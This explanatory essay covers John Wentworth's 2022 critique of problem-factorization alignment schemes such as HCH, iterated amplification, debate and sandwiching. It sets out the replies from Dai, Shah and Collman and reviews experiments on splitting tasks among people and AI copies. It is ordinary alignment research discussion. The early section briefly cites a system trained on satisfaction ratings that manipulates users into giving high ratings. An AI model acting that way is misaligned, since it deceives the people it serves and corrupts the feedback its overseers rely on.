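# John Wentworth's "Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment" and its critics

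## What Wentworth argued against, and why

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, published "Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment" on the online forum LessWrong on 5 August 2022. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Several proposals for aligning very capable AI depended on problem factorization, which means splitting a problem into subproblems that separate workers can solve, then combining their answers. Wentworth argued that these proposals would fail because people are bad at splitting hard problems, and a system that imitates people would be bad at it too.

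### Why researchers wanted to split problems

To train an AI system on a task, someone has to show it good work or grade the work it produces. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, listed tasks for which nobody can do either, such as setting economic policy and securing a large computer network. One person cannot take in enough of such a task to judge an answer, and waiting years to see how the economy fared is too slow for training. Developers then use an easier measure, and a system that optimizes strongly for that measure can fail to achieve the goal it stands in for. For instance, a system trained to raise users' reported satisfaction may manipulate them into giving high ratings.

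Short tasks are easier to handle because a model can learn to imitate a person's fifteen minutes of reading and reasoning, and another person can check the result. A faithful imitation should also keep the person's ordinary sense of what the asker wants, which makes the approach attractive for safety. But the imitation can do only what one person can do in fifteen minutes. Researchers hoped to overcome that limit by joining many short tasks into a tree.

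The best-known design is Paul Christiano's HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is an imagined tree in which a person with little time answers a question by passing subquestions to copies of herself, who can do the same. Suppose that each worker has 15 minutes and may ask two subquestions, and that the tree runs ten levels below the top. The person at the top is asked which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. She cannot settle that in 15 minutes, so she asks one copy which design would serve riders better and another which would cost less. The second copy sees only the cost question. She splits it into construction and maintenance, and hands those to two more copies. Workers at the tenth level cannot delegate, so they answer from whatever they can find out in their 15 minutes. Each worker above them combines the two answers she gets back and passes a single answer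 to the worker above her.

The rows of this tree hold 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 workers, for a total of 2,047 workers and about 512 hours of work, roughly a quarter of a working year. If everyone on a row works at the same time, the answer arrives in under three hours. Ten more levels would bring the total to about two million workers and 524,000 hours, or about 260 working years, and the idealised version has infinitely many levels.

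The person at the top reads two answers and never sees the work of the other 2,044 people, so the result depends heavily on how the questions are split. In the ten-level tree, 1,023 workers must each divide their question into two self-contained subproblems, which other workers can solve without knowing the wider problem.

Nobody can copy a person two thousand times, so iterated amplification trains a model to approximate HCH. The model learns to imitate a person who has copies of the previous model to help, and the step repeats with the new model as the helper. Each round adds roughly one level to the tree. Christiano and colleagues tried the scheme on five small algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network, and the model learned them almost as quickly as it did from the correct answers. However, a hand-written program, not a person, split the puzzles,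 and the researchers acknowledged that the tests gave no evidence about whether people can split interesting real problems. Wentworth's post attacks the untested assumption that people can.

The post discusses two related ideas, debate and sandwiching. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge and point out flaws in each other's case, so the judge only has to examine small parts of a very long argument. Sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed about a year earlier, tests whether non-experts can get expert-quality work from a model that knows more than they do, with experts checking the result. Wentworth treats sandwiching as a kind of factorization that separates the expert knowledge from the purpose. A commenter disagreed, arguing that sandwiching is a way to grade any technique the non-experts use, whether or not that technique splits up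 the problem.

### A deliberately one-sided post

The post is the second in what Wentworth expected to become a series of "uncharitable rants" about alignment proposals, after one called "Godzilla Strategies". He opens by saying that the rants convey his underlying intuitions and not his considered opinions, which are "usually more kind". He wanted to make the intuitions public so that people could dispute them directly. One commenter objected that this leaves others to correct the errors and write the balanced version, and that working out a considered view would be more cooperative. Wentworth agreed with the criticism but still thought the format worthwhile, partly because rants are quick enough that he would actually write them.

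Wentworth had held the intuition for some years. In the summer of 2019, Christiano told him about HCH and about experiments planned by Ought, a nonprofit. Ought's research programme, factored cognition, tests whether people can do complex thinking by dividing it into self-contained subproblems. Wentworth recalls asking what the fallback was once the experiments failed, and recalls Christiano answering that they would return to more foundational research. Ought's relay experiment, in which a chain of people worked on programming puzzles for a few minutes each, did go badly, and Wentworth had been content to let such results put an end to the idea.

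By 2022 he feared the reverse, because new researchers were arriving from university faster than experiments could discourage them from pursuing factorization. Many of them took an introductory course that covered factorization but, to his knowledge, left out Ought's result. He guessed that splitting up problems sounds plausible to people who have seen production lines but have never had an office job at a company with more than a dozen staff. He asked readers whether their own jobs supported this guess.

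### The infinite bureaucracy

Wentworth calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy", a name that summarises most of his argument. HCH is structured like an organisation whose members each see only a fragment of the whole, and existing organisations of that kind work badly. He similarly calls Debate an "Extremely Long Jury Trial", and juries are not known for their accuracy. He writes that later schemes mostly add boxes and arrows until their resemblance to some failing institution is no longer obvious, though he immediately adds that this is probably too harsh.

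Christiano and colleagues had defended HCH against the comparison by arguing that copies of a model, each trained only to solve the problem in front of it, have none of the incentives, politics or conflicting preferences that trouble human organisations. Wentworth replies that most real bureaucrats are decent people honestly trying to help, and their organisations are incompetent anyway.

He had explained this at more length in December 2021, in the comments on his earlier post "The Plan", drawing on his time in and around organisations that were trying to grow. The people at the top cannot write instructions that cover every case, and they lack the time to decide each doubtful case themselves. Their subordinates therefore make many judgement calls, much as judges do with statutes, rather than simply carrying out orders as outsiders imagine. Some bureaucracies even have the same purpose as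 HCH. A government intelligence service, for example, exists to inform a decision-maker at the top, and in Wentworth's experience such bodies are no less dysfunctional than others. He bases these claims on first-hand knowledge and offers no measurements.

Wentworth attributes this to a shortage of coordination and good interfaces in organisations. He had written an essay on each in 2020. An interface is the agreed boundary between two pieces of work, which sets out what each side must know about the other. In *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, Wentworth recalls overhearing a designer ask an engineer to put one part of a web page at the top and leave everything else where it was. The engineer answered that putting it at the top would push everything else down. They went on like this for about half an hour. The designer's tools built a page from the bottom up, and the engineer's built it from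 the top down. Both wanted the same page, but neither realised which fact about their own tools the other was missing.

*Coordination as a Scarce Resource* gives the example of a car dealership, which also involves no bad intent. The salespeople do not know which cars the marketing department is advertising, because the two departments sit apart and seldom talk. When a customer calls about an advertised car, the result is confusion.

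As evidence that these shortages are real, Wentworth points to what people pay to relieve them. Lawyers, tax accountants and programmers earn their living largely by translating between what clients want and a system the clients do not understand. Jobs that consist mostly of coordination, such as management, investment banking and property development, are known for high pay, and people in those jobs who handle more complicated coordination tend to earn more. But pay is an indirect measure. A reader of the coordination essay suggested that the high wages may partly reflect trust, credentials and access to money or restricted information, and a tree of identical copies would have little use for most of those.

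Applied to HCH, the claim means that someone has to invent an interface for each of those 1,023 splits within minutes. Wentworth thinks people rarely find a good new way to divide a problem, and that anyone who could do so reliably and at scale could make a great deal of money.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who trained as a physicist, supported Wentworth with a passage from a 2021 post about engineering teams. Byrnes grants that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could, but in his experience they do it by constantly explaining things to each other until their understandings of the task overlap heavily. He argues that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not replace them. Any simplified description of one part of a design leaves out something that matters to another part, and the project would fail because nobody understood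 the task well enough to do their piece of it.

At his last job, Byrnes sketched algorithms, read specification sheets for lasers and programmable chips, and worked out what the end users needed, though he was not especially good at every one of them. He did all three because the best answer to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, which someone who knew only about the laser would have missed. Byrnes also noted that even the keenest advocates of factored cognition say only that it might work and is worth trying, and he did not dispute that.

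### The lawyer and the business owner

Wentworth liked sandwiching as an experiment because it tests the kind of split that alignment plans need. He rejected Cotra's view that nobody yet knows how hard it will be, because he thought people run the experiment all the time. One example is a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner has a rough idea of what the contract should achieve but doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. The lawyer corresponds to the model and the owner to the non-expert. Sandwiching succeeds if the two produce a contract as good as one written by an owner who is also an expert in contract law.

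He expects the expert owner to do much better because people generally do not know which parts of their knowledge matter to the other side, which is also how he explains the trouble between specialists in *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*. An owner without legal expertise cannot tell which facts about the business have legal consequences, and the lawyer cannot ask about facts nobody has mentioned.

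Wentworth says he has seen the same pattern twice himself. At a technology start-up, a product designer who could also program did far better than a designer working through an engineer. And a borrower who understood mortgages got a better one than a borrower who relied on a well-meaning salesman. He predicts that sandwiching will be hard too, because people have had such problems for centuries and have strong financial reasons to solve them, yet no good general solution exists. Both examples are recollections, unsupported by any count of contracts or mortgages. They also set a demanding standard. An owner working with an expert may do worse than an owner who is also an expert, but still write a far better contract than the owner could alone.

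### Judgement that cannot be delegated

A shortage of interfaces might only make HCH wasteful, and one commenter on "The Plan" argued that HCH's tree of workers was never supposed to be efficient. Wentworth replied that some of the limits would remain no matter how many workers the tree had.

One difficulty is knowing whom to believe. Buying petrol is simple, as Wentworth observes in *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, because the grades and measures are standard, but buying intellectual work is hard because a non-expert often cannot tell a good job from a sloppy one. Asking for advice is unlikely to solve this, because a person who lacks the background to distinguish real expertise from prestigious fakery very likely also lacks the background to identify people who can. Asking for advice about advisers raises the same problem again. Extra workers can supply more recommendations, but the person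 at the top still has to choose among them.

The top-level question can go wrong in a similar way. If the person at the top states it badly, everyone below works on the wrong problem, and none of them knows what that person meant. The same commenter proposed giving the whole question to many competing teams, who would criticise each other's work and check back whenever the wording seemed ambiguous. Wentworth answered that a question put into English is already an imperfect stand-in for what its author has in mind. Software developers often build the wrong thing even after someone explains the entire problem in reasonable detail, without splitting it up, and checking back only helps with ambiguities that somebody notices.

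Watching the tree at work would not expose the fault either, because an observer who does not know which questions a good inquiry requires cannot see that they are missing. Wentworth therefore concluded that even a hand-picked team could not count on learning from HCH what precautions HCH needs. He conceded that the argument applies equally to a person's own reasoning, but said that people have no alternative to relying on that.

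### What Wentworth grants

Wentworth agreed that a hundred people get more done in a month than one person does. He asked whether they still can when each of them has only a small, simple task and nobody carries a large part of the whole. Some readers took him to be saying that groups achieve nothing. One objected that when companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator sold or listed for over $100 million, they almost always had more than 100 employees. Wentworth thought that high valuations lead to hiring more than the reverse, and recalled that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. Headcounts also don't answer his question, since a company with hundreds of staff may still depend on a few people who understand most of the product.

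He also grants that some problems split well, as production lines and competitive markets in interchangeable goods show, and he was a lot more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But he denies that people have a general ability to split problems. A plan that relies mainly on factorization needs that ability because it has to split every subproblem of alignment, and then the subproblems of those, and a single one that people cannot split could spoil the result.

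## Replies: why copies of an AI might not fail as a bureaucracy does

Wentworth used offices, contracts and juries as evidence about how a tree of copied workers would perform. Most of his critics granted that offices often work badly, but thought a tree of copies would lack some of the conditions that cause this. They disagreed about which conditions matter.

### Shared goals and free labour

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, pointed to two differences between people in a real organisation and copies of an AI. People have different interests, even when most of them consciously want to help. They are also expensive, so organisations economise on them. Dai asked whether coordination would still be scarce if one could cheaply add more coordinators. He had looked through some of the essays Wentworth linked to and found no explanation of why the usual problems of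 organisations would persist if workers were cheap and shared the same interests.

Wentworth replied that the workers in HCH and similar proposals imitate people, so he expected human failings to carry over. He thought that different interests mattered little in practice. He gave more weight to cost, because good coordinators are very expensive. But he would expect organisations to spend the largest share of their budgets on coordinators if each extra one kept helping, and few do. This suggested that extra coordinators eventually stop helping, though he saw another possible explanation. Managers do most of the coordinating and also decide whom to hire, so they may avoid hiring coordinators who would compete with them for influence.

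Dai's view came from the theory of the firm, the branch of economics that studies why companies exist when people could buy and sell each other's services. Its models assume that people want different things. A buyer and a seller who each want the better half of a deal will hide what they would accept, so some deals that would benefit both never happen. If they cared only about the total gain, neither would have a reason to hide this. Dai argued that without conflicting interests most of the inefficiency in these models disappears, and it becomes puzzling that large hierarchical firms exist at all.

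Wentworth had read some of the same literature and thought the main difficulty was credit assignment, or working out whose work caused a good or bad result. Economists usually treat credit as a way to motivate people, but it also carries information. A company that cannot tell which department caused a loss will struggle to prevent the next one, however loyal its staff are. Prices carry information too, so Wentworth expected them to be useful even among people who share a goal.

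A commenter supported him with an example from a shared house early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They later replaced the rules with a charge of $1 per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of infection. Each person did as they liked, added up their risk, and paid the house. Everyone trusted everyone else to report honestly, yet the charge still saved a great deal of negotiation, because it showed each person how much their outing would burden the others. The commenter's colleagues also sometimes paid each other for favours such as staying late for a meeting. Occasionally a colleague named a far higher price than the commenter expected, which revealed a burden the commenter had not known about.

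The price still has to be right, and another reader thought $1 per microcovid was much too high, since it values one infection at $1 million. On that reader's rough assumptions, one infection in a house of 15 would lead to about ten infections and 0.002 expected deaths, which come to $20,000 at $10 million per life. The estimate leaves out lasting illness, but it suggests that honest people with a common aim can agree on a badly wrong price.

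Dai accepted that prices help people who share a goal, but added that people with conflicting goals also distort prices in their own favour, causing a further loss. He argued that if finding out how much an action burdens someone else is merely slow and laborious, a tree with unlimited free workers can do it. He asked why shared goals and unlimited free labour would not be enough to overcome the problems of real organisations.

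Wentworth did not answer that question directly, but he did answer a related one, about how experience of human institutions could show that assigning credit would still be hard if nobody tried to claim too much of it. He said that most of the start-ups he had worked at had about 20 people, who generally shared the company's aims but still had plenty of coordination problems. This is reasonable evidence that goodwill isn't enough, though it comes from one person's memory. But start-ups pay for every hour of work, so they aren't evidence of what goodwill and free labour could achieve together. His closest answer to the original question is his earlier argument that some judgements, such as whom to believe, cannot be delegated however many workers there are.

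Extra labour would also take some resources in a version that someone could build. One commenter noted that running more copies side by side takes few resources, but making the tree deeper takes further rounds of training. Dai was sceptical of HCH too, and objected mainly to Wentworth's confidence.

### How a false alarm climbs an honest tree

Wentworth had written that selection pressures produce office politics regardless of what people intend, and Dai could not see how this applied to HCH. In Wentworth's example, a worker far down the tree ignores her question and sends back a warning that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with an argument attached. The worker above her finds the argument compelling and passes it on, and so does the next. Wentworth calls this memetic selection. Workers pass persuasive answers up the tree more often than others, whether or not those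 answers are true, and this can happen without anyone lying.

Some invented odds illustrate how strong the effect could be. In the ten-level tree described earlier, a message from the bottom row reaches the top only if ten workers in turn accept it. If each has a 50% chance of accepting a dull falsehood, it reaches the top about once in 1,000 tries, compared with about 60% of the time for a gripping falsehood that each has a 95% chance of accepting. A larger tree also produces more gripping falsehoods. If one worker in 100 writes one, the ten-level tree contains about 20 of them and a twenty-level tree about 21,000. They compete on the way up, so the few that reach the top may be extremely persuasive.

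Wentworth thought ordinary human habits would make this worse. Even people who aren't seeking credit tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, which makes those answers more convincing.

One commenter suggested that HCH is vulnerable mainly because its workers rarely test anything, and asked about a version in which they could run experiments on many of the subquestions. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic about that version, but he did not expect experiments to remove the problem, because people also tend to avoid tests they expect to prove them wrong. When a prediction fails, they may blame the answer to someone else's subquestion. Experiments also help only where workers can run them, and many claims about how a future AI system will behave are hard to test in advance.

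Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, agreed that message selection could turn out to be a major problem, but he knew of no good real-world evidence that it alone would make teams of agents worthless. Wentworth's example explains how the problem can arise but doesn't measure how often it does, so the size of the danger remains unknown.

### Shah's four differences

Shah was more hopeful about problem factorization than Wentworth and gave four reasons why an organisation made of AI copies would differ from a human one.

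Shah first argued that typical staff in a typical bureaucracy do not seem committed to its official goals. Wentworth asked why imitations of people would be any different. Shah answered that he was picturing an AI system trained to do a task about as well as a person, which tries only to do that task, rather than a simulated person with a full set of human wants. He admitted that producing such a system may be the hard part, but considered that a separate problem from bureaucracy. He added that even copies with ordinary human desires would have less politics, because they would be identical. Wentworth said he had mostly been thinking of selection pressures, which do not depend on motives. The two were therefore partly discussing different problems, since Shah's answer addresses selfish workers but not the selection of messages.

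Shah's next point was that an organisation of people has to teach its working methods to every member, while developers who use one model for every position have to teach it only once. For instance, ten hours of training for each of the 2,047 workers in the ten-level tree would take 20,470 hours. With copies, developers could spend all of those hours devising and rehearsing a single protocol, an agreed set of rules for how workers divide tasks and report back. Shah had largely predicted the poor results of Ought's relay experiment, but he suspected that the participants would have done significantly better with a protocol designed in advance.

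Wentworth wrote "This one I buy", though he remained moderately sceptical about how much it would help. He argued that if HCH will outperform existing institutions because of better protocols, those protocols should be central to the proposals, and researchers should urgently test them on people. He credited Ought with doing roughly that kind of work and knew of nobody else who was.

Shah and Wentworth disagreed most about size. If each worker can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of iterated amplification approximate an organisation of 2^100 workers, or about 10^30. Shah said the approximation would probably be poor, but that an organisation so much larger than any human bureaucracy could use different kinds of strategies. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He said this trend might reverse at some enormous size, but that one could say the same about anything,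 and he wanted a specific reason to expect a reversal.

Shah largely conceded this point. He agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if each larger organisation does at least slightly better than the one before. He also agreed that support for this assumption has to come from his other points and from the success of small teams. He had mentioned size mainly to warn against trusting intuitions about huge trees, such as doubts that HCH could out-think the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan.

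Another commenter noted that iterated amplification should also improve the workers from round to round. One tree's failure on an important problem would then matter less, provided the next model was better. That improvement still depends on whether the tree does better than a single worker.

The remaining difference Shah saw between a bureaucracy and a tree of AI copies was that outsiders watch large organisations and impose rules on them that small teams can ignore. He presumed that nobody would do this to the copies. Another commenter suggested that safety requirements, such as making each copy keep its reasoning transparent, might have the same effect as those rules. Shah thought that developers would choose their feedback on a model's reasoning more carefully than the public chooses rules for bureaucracies, but he was unsure whether requiring transparency might itself be a harmful rule.

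Shah and Wentworth clarified their disagreement by each imagining an organisation made of copies of himself. Shah thought a group of Shahs would do much better than one, as long as they had time to learn a protocol and adapt it. Wentworth thought a small team of Wentworths would do far better than he could alone, and that a large group would do fine, mainly because it would leave most of its members unused. They therefore agreed about small teams whose members know their methods well, but disagreed about adding huge numbers of workers who each see very little.

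### Growing companies and the single bad split

A more practical objection is that companies probably wouldn't keep hiring if extra people were useless. One commenter asked whether big companies, by definition, work on problems that can be split among people. Another guessed, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so 100 people produce about ten times as much as one. That increase would be a good return if extra workers cost almost nothing, though a poor one at normal wages.

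Wentworth returned to the puzzle of large firms in *Why Large Bureaucratic Organizations?* (2024), attributing them partly to managers who seek status by having people beneath them. A commenter, faul_sname, gave a simpler explanation. In the commenter's example, a company has 50 employees and a billion users who each bring in 25 cents a year. A new employee who costs $250,000 a year pays for herself if she attracts a million more users or raises annual revenue per user by 0.025 cents, so the company can sensibly keep hiring long after its main product works.

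The status explanation accounts for headcount, but it doesn't show that the original product was easy to split. The 50 people who built it may have needed to understand most of it. But Wentworth's counterexample, Instagram, is also weaker than it looks, because the company had no revenue when Facebook bought it. The status explanation also helps Dai somewhat, because if rivalry between managers causes much of the waste in large firms, copies that do not care about rank would avoid that part of it.

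Wentworth's main answer, that one unsplittable subproblem could make the plan fail, does not depend on the comparison with companies. A calculation shows how reliably people would have to split problems for the plan to work. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan needs 300 splits, that each has a 99% chance of being sound, that they fail independently, and that any bad split ruins the result. The chance that all 300 are sound is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If workers notice and repair 90% of the bad splits, each split has only a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and the plan succeeds about 74% of the time. The table also covers the 1,023 splits of the ten-level tree and a higher rate of repair.

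| Number of splits | Success with no repairs | Success if workers repair 90% of bad splits | Success if workers repair 99% of bad splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

Noticing bad splits therefore matters at least as much as making good ones. But the assumptions can be challenged. Many bad splits would do little damage, and a plan that tries several approaches may need only one to work. Copies of one model are also likely to make similar mistakes. For a given average error rate, this concentrates the mistakes in fewer plans, so a particular plan is more likely to have none. But the mistakes are also less likely to be repaired, because a copy checking the work may have the same blind spot as the copy that did it.

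### Whether criticism can find what is missing

In December 2021, in the comments on "The Plan", Joe Collman had made the best case that HCH could notice bad splits. He was the commenter who argued that HCH was never meant to be efficient. HCH could spend more than 99% of its effort on guarding against error, he wrote, and its competing teams might resemble science, failing more often than they succeed. Real bureaucracies have to pay for such checks, and their members do not share the same values. Collman did not claim that HCH could solve every problem, but where it could not, he saw no strong reason to expect a wrong answer rather than an admission of its limits and advice on how to proceed.

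Wentworth objected that the person at the top has to choose to spend the effort this way and then make it useful, which takes a rare managerial skill. He also noticed that whenever someone raised a problem with HCH, a defender said that the people in it could take some precaution. HCH therefore depended on a long, unwritten list of precautions, and Wentworth wanted to see the whole list before relying on it.

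Collman replied that of course there was such a list, and that this was why the system included people. If designers could write everything down beforehand, they probably wouldn't need the people. He was fairly confident that a hand-picked team with a couple of weeks and access to HCH would find the precautions he and others had thought of, or better ones.

Wentworth argued that having the tree itself draw up the list would not solve the problem, because the workers would first need to know which questions to ask in order to find the right questions, and asking more workers only moves the difficulty down a level. Watching the tree also would not reveal a question that nobody in it had thought to ask. In 2022 a commenter proposed devoting 90% or 99% of the work to designing incentives, monitoring the workers and training them to reason well. Wentworth similarly answered that HCH would have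 to do that work too, and he thought each part of it was about as hard as alignment.

His argument is persuasive for questions that nobody asks, but it doesn't cover every bad way to divide a problem. Two teams that divide a problem differently may reach conflicting answers and so learn that something is wrong, even if neither knows what. A critic can also find a mistake in work she could not have produced. One commenter on the 2024 post, Noosphere89, argued that for many natural problems, checking a solution is far easier than producing one. Redundancy should therefore get more mistakes fixed, though nobody in these discussions estimated how many more. It helps least when every team overlooks the same thing.

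Collman's defence is stronger for HCH, an idealised tree that nobody can build, than for iterated amplification, the version that developers could train. He conceded that iterated amplification would not have the resources for the elaborate communities of critics he imagined for HCH, although he noted that extra caution need only multiply human training time by a constant.

### A society of small teams

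Wentworth called copying people a potential "game changer", but he thought HCH was a terrible way to organise the copies. If copies of him filled every position in the tree, he expected them to refuse politely and return something like "lol nope".

But he thought the same copies might do well in a simulated society. They would form many small teams that worked together in person and exchanged ideas with other teams on forums like LessWrong. They would offer bounties for solving problems, hire independent contractors, and trade on predictions of who would win the bounties. *Why Large Bureaucratic Organizations?* similarly opens with a world of typical Wentworths that has no large bureaucracies because nobody would build one, work for one or buy from one.

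A commenter answered that a stronger version of HCH could contain such a society. Its workers can pass each other pointers, references that let one worker consult another's work or resume an earlier conversation. The commenter admitted that nobody could count on the workers to use them reliably. Each position could also hold a team of chosen researchers instead of one person. Wentworth replied that at some point this amounts to simulating the alignment research community, which he meant to write about separately.

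This is a substantial concession, because it keeps the cheap copies and gives up only the small, self-contained tasks. But those tasks were attractive largely because 15 minutes of work is far easier to imitate and check than months of life in a research community.

Wentworth distrusted his own optimism about copies of himself. He wrote that most people probably believe a society of their copies would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are probably wrong. He thought his copies would watch for message selection but was not confident they would avoid it, and he was much more pessimistic about copies of most other people.

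### What would settle the dispute

Dai and Wentworth need to know whether conflicting interests or missing information causes most of the trouble in organisations. Small groups with a shared goal offer some evidence, but a better comparison would be groups that share a goal and also have far more staff than they could normally afford. If those groups still failed at the boundaries between tasks, that would answer Dai's question by pointing to missing information as the main cause.

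Collman's reply depends largely on how often workers notice a bad split before the final answer reaches the top. Researchers could test this by planting faulty splits in problems with known solutions and counting how many the workers find. They would need to count splits with missing questions separately, since workers may be good at spotting contradictions but poor at spotting omissions.

Shah's case depends on whether easily made copies and a rehearsed protocol improve the result or only reduce the resources needed to get it. Experimenters could test this by keeping the total working time fixed, varying how many workers share it, and letting some groups practise a protocol beforehand. If practised groups kept their advantage as each worker's share shrank to a few minutes, Wentworth's comparison with bureaucracies would be much weaker.

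## Tests of splitting problems, with people and with AI agents

A direct test of Wentworth's argument would give each worker only a small piece of a hard problem and make the workers divide the problem themselves. Most experiments do only one of these, and in many the researchers choose the split beforehand.

### Ten-minute turns

Ought ran its relay experiment from September to November 2018 and wrote it up in 2020. A volunteer worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to another volunteer who had not seen any of it. This continued until someone computed the correct answer. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need mathematical insight and working code. One problem is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. A person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

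The 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which would often have been enough for one person to solve one. But they spread their time unevenly, and 15 of the problems had chains of five people or fewer.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a puzzle about numbers that contain every digit. Their code recorded the digits in each number, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as absent, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. The organisers thought it probably contributed to the failure, because ten minutes was too short for a player to find one bad line in such a large problem. This is a bad sign for Collman's hope that extra workers would catch errors, although he imagined whole teams devoted to criticism, which the relay did not have.

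One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a specific job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Anyone could do that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Finding a bug, by contrast, often required understanding both the problem and the code. Self-contained subproblems helped, but players could not always find them.

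Wentworth's account in the rant is harsher. He remembered turns of about five minutes, though he was unsure of the figure. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work, until one person ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth wrote that this basically matched the official write-up. But the write-up also describes players who quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer, and a chain whose answer was wrong by only 0.00000001. It reports that relay was less efficient than working alone, but not necessarily much less efficient, because the comparison was not rigorous and players might improve with experience.

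Shah made his prediction before anyone played. For one especially hard problem, he expected the relay to take more than 50 times as long as he would alone, or over 250 hours of work and 1,500 players. He guessed it would never succeed unless one player could solve the problem in ten minutes. He was more hopeful about a 45-minute problem. He imagined the fifth player ignoring the first four, working out the answer and leaving instructions for later players to turn into code. This is close to what the participant told Wentworth. Shah later said he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns.

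The relay players had little time, but each could read the full problem and all the notes rather than just a small piece. They also had not rehearsed a protocol, so the experiment does not test Shah's argument that copies of an AI could practise one together and do much better.

### Judging one step of an argument

Ought restricted its workers more severely in a 2020 experiment called factored evaluation. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built a tree of subclaims and short quotations to support the claim, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of this argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. At least four judges rated each step, and the argument passed only if every step passed.

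The analysis covered 2,722 judgements on 49 trees, about half of them for false claims. Judges at depth 0 saw only the claim and were guessing, with an accuracy of 0.55. At depth 1 they also saw quotations, and accuracy was 0.65. At depth 2 the argument ran through subclaims, with about four steps per tree, and accuracy was 0.69.

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step afterwards, separately for each depth, using the same trees. This fitting raised even the guesses at depth 0 slightly above chance. With other cut-offs, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 0.59 or 0.55, and Ought said the results did not show whether depth 2 was really better than depth 1. The best setting wrongly accepted only one false claim, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

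Ought then examined the errors using a simpler cut-off, under which the judges accepted nine false claims. In eight of these, they overlooked missing evidence. For example, one claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Both sounded relevant, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The opposing expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and no single quotation exposed the gap.

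Complicated steps also contributed to eight of the nine errors. The judges rejected 12 true claims, most often because the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to fit into a small tree. For example, a review might suggest over two paragraphs that a film is good without stating it in any one sentence.

This supports Wentworth's argument that workers with a narrow view will miss what they haven't been shown. The judges were as restricted as the workers he had in mind. However, experts who had read the whole review divided the argument for them, so the experiment tested whether such workers can check a split, not make one. The judges might also have done better with explanations alongside the opposing quotations, which Ought proposed adding.

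The experiment resembles sandwiching, since experts held the correct answers while people who knew less tried to reach them. The commenter who disagreed with Wentworth argued that sandwiching can be used to evaluate any technique. If so, factored evaluation tests one of those techniques, and its weak results count against only that one. A non-expert who questioned a model at length about the whole problem could still do well.

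Another commenter doubted that the lawyer and the business owner showed how sandwiching would turn out, because their difficulty is in communicating between two human brains. The commenter recalled that in chess and Go, people were at first better than machines, then teams of people and machines beat either alone, and eventually human input only made the machine's play worse. If other fields follow the same pattern, non-experts would work well with a model for a while and then become a hindrance, whether or not anyone had learned to split problems.

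### When researchers supply the split

Wentworth also complained that the introductory course for new researchers included two papers whose decent results came from choosing tasks that were easy to split and writing the splits into the program. This fairly describes the five puzzles in the 2018 work on iterated amplification. In one, the model is given a rule for rearranging up to 64 items and must find where an item ends up after a given number of applications. For 12 applications, the program splits the question in two, first where the item is after six, then where an item starting from there would be after six more. In another, the model adds up a function's values over every string that fits a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*. The program replaces the first asterisk with 0, then with 1, and adds the two totals.

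Such splits lose nothing, because each subquestion contains everything needed to answer it. Christiano and colleagues needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of splits per puzzle, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. They saw this as a sign that learning to split a task can take far fewer examples than learning to do it. They also set a lower standard than Wentworth did for whether splitting works. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the next model still has something to learn from, so a very inefficient split can be useful.

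*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took splitting much further. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had usually failed beyond five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to separate copies of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each copy received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded overlong or badly formatted answers and accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of every alternative. It finished the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

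If mistakes are independent, each vote is right with probability p, and the winner must lead by k votes, the chance of getting all s moves right is (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s). When p is 99.9%, that chance is practically zero with a single vote per move, about 35% with a lead of two, and 99.9% with a lead of three.

Redundancy can therefore be very effective, as Collman hoped, if copies of one model do not tend to make the same mistakes. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full puzzle, though, a few moves were unusually error-prone, and one took 18 rounds.

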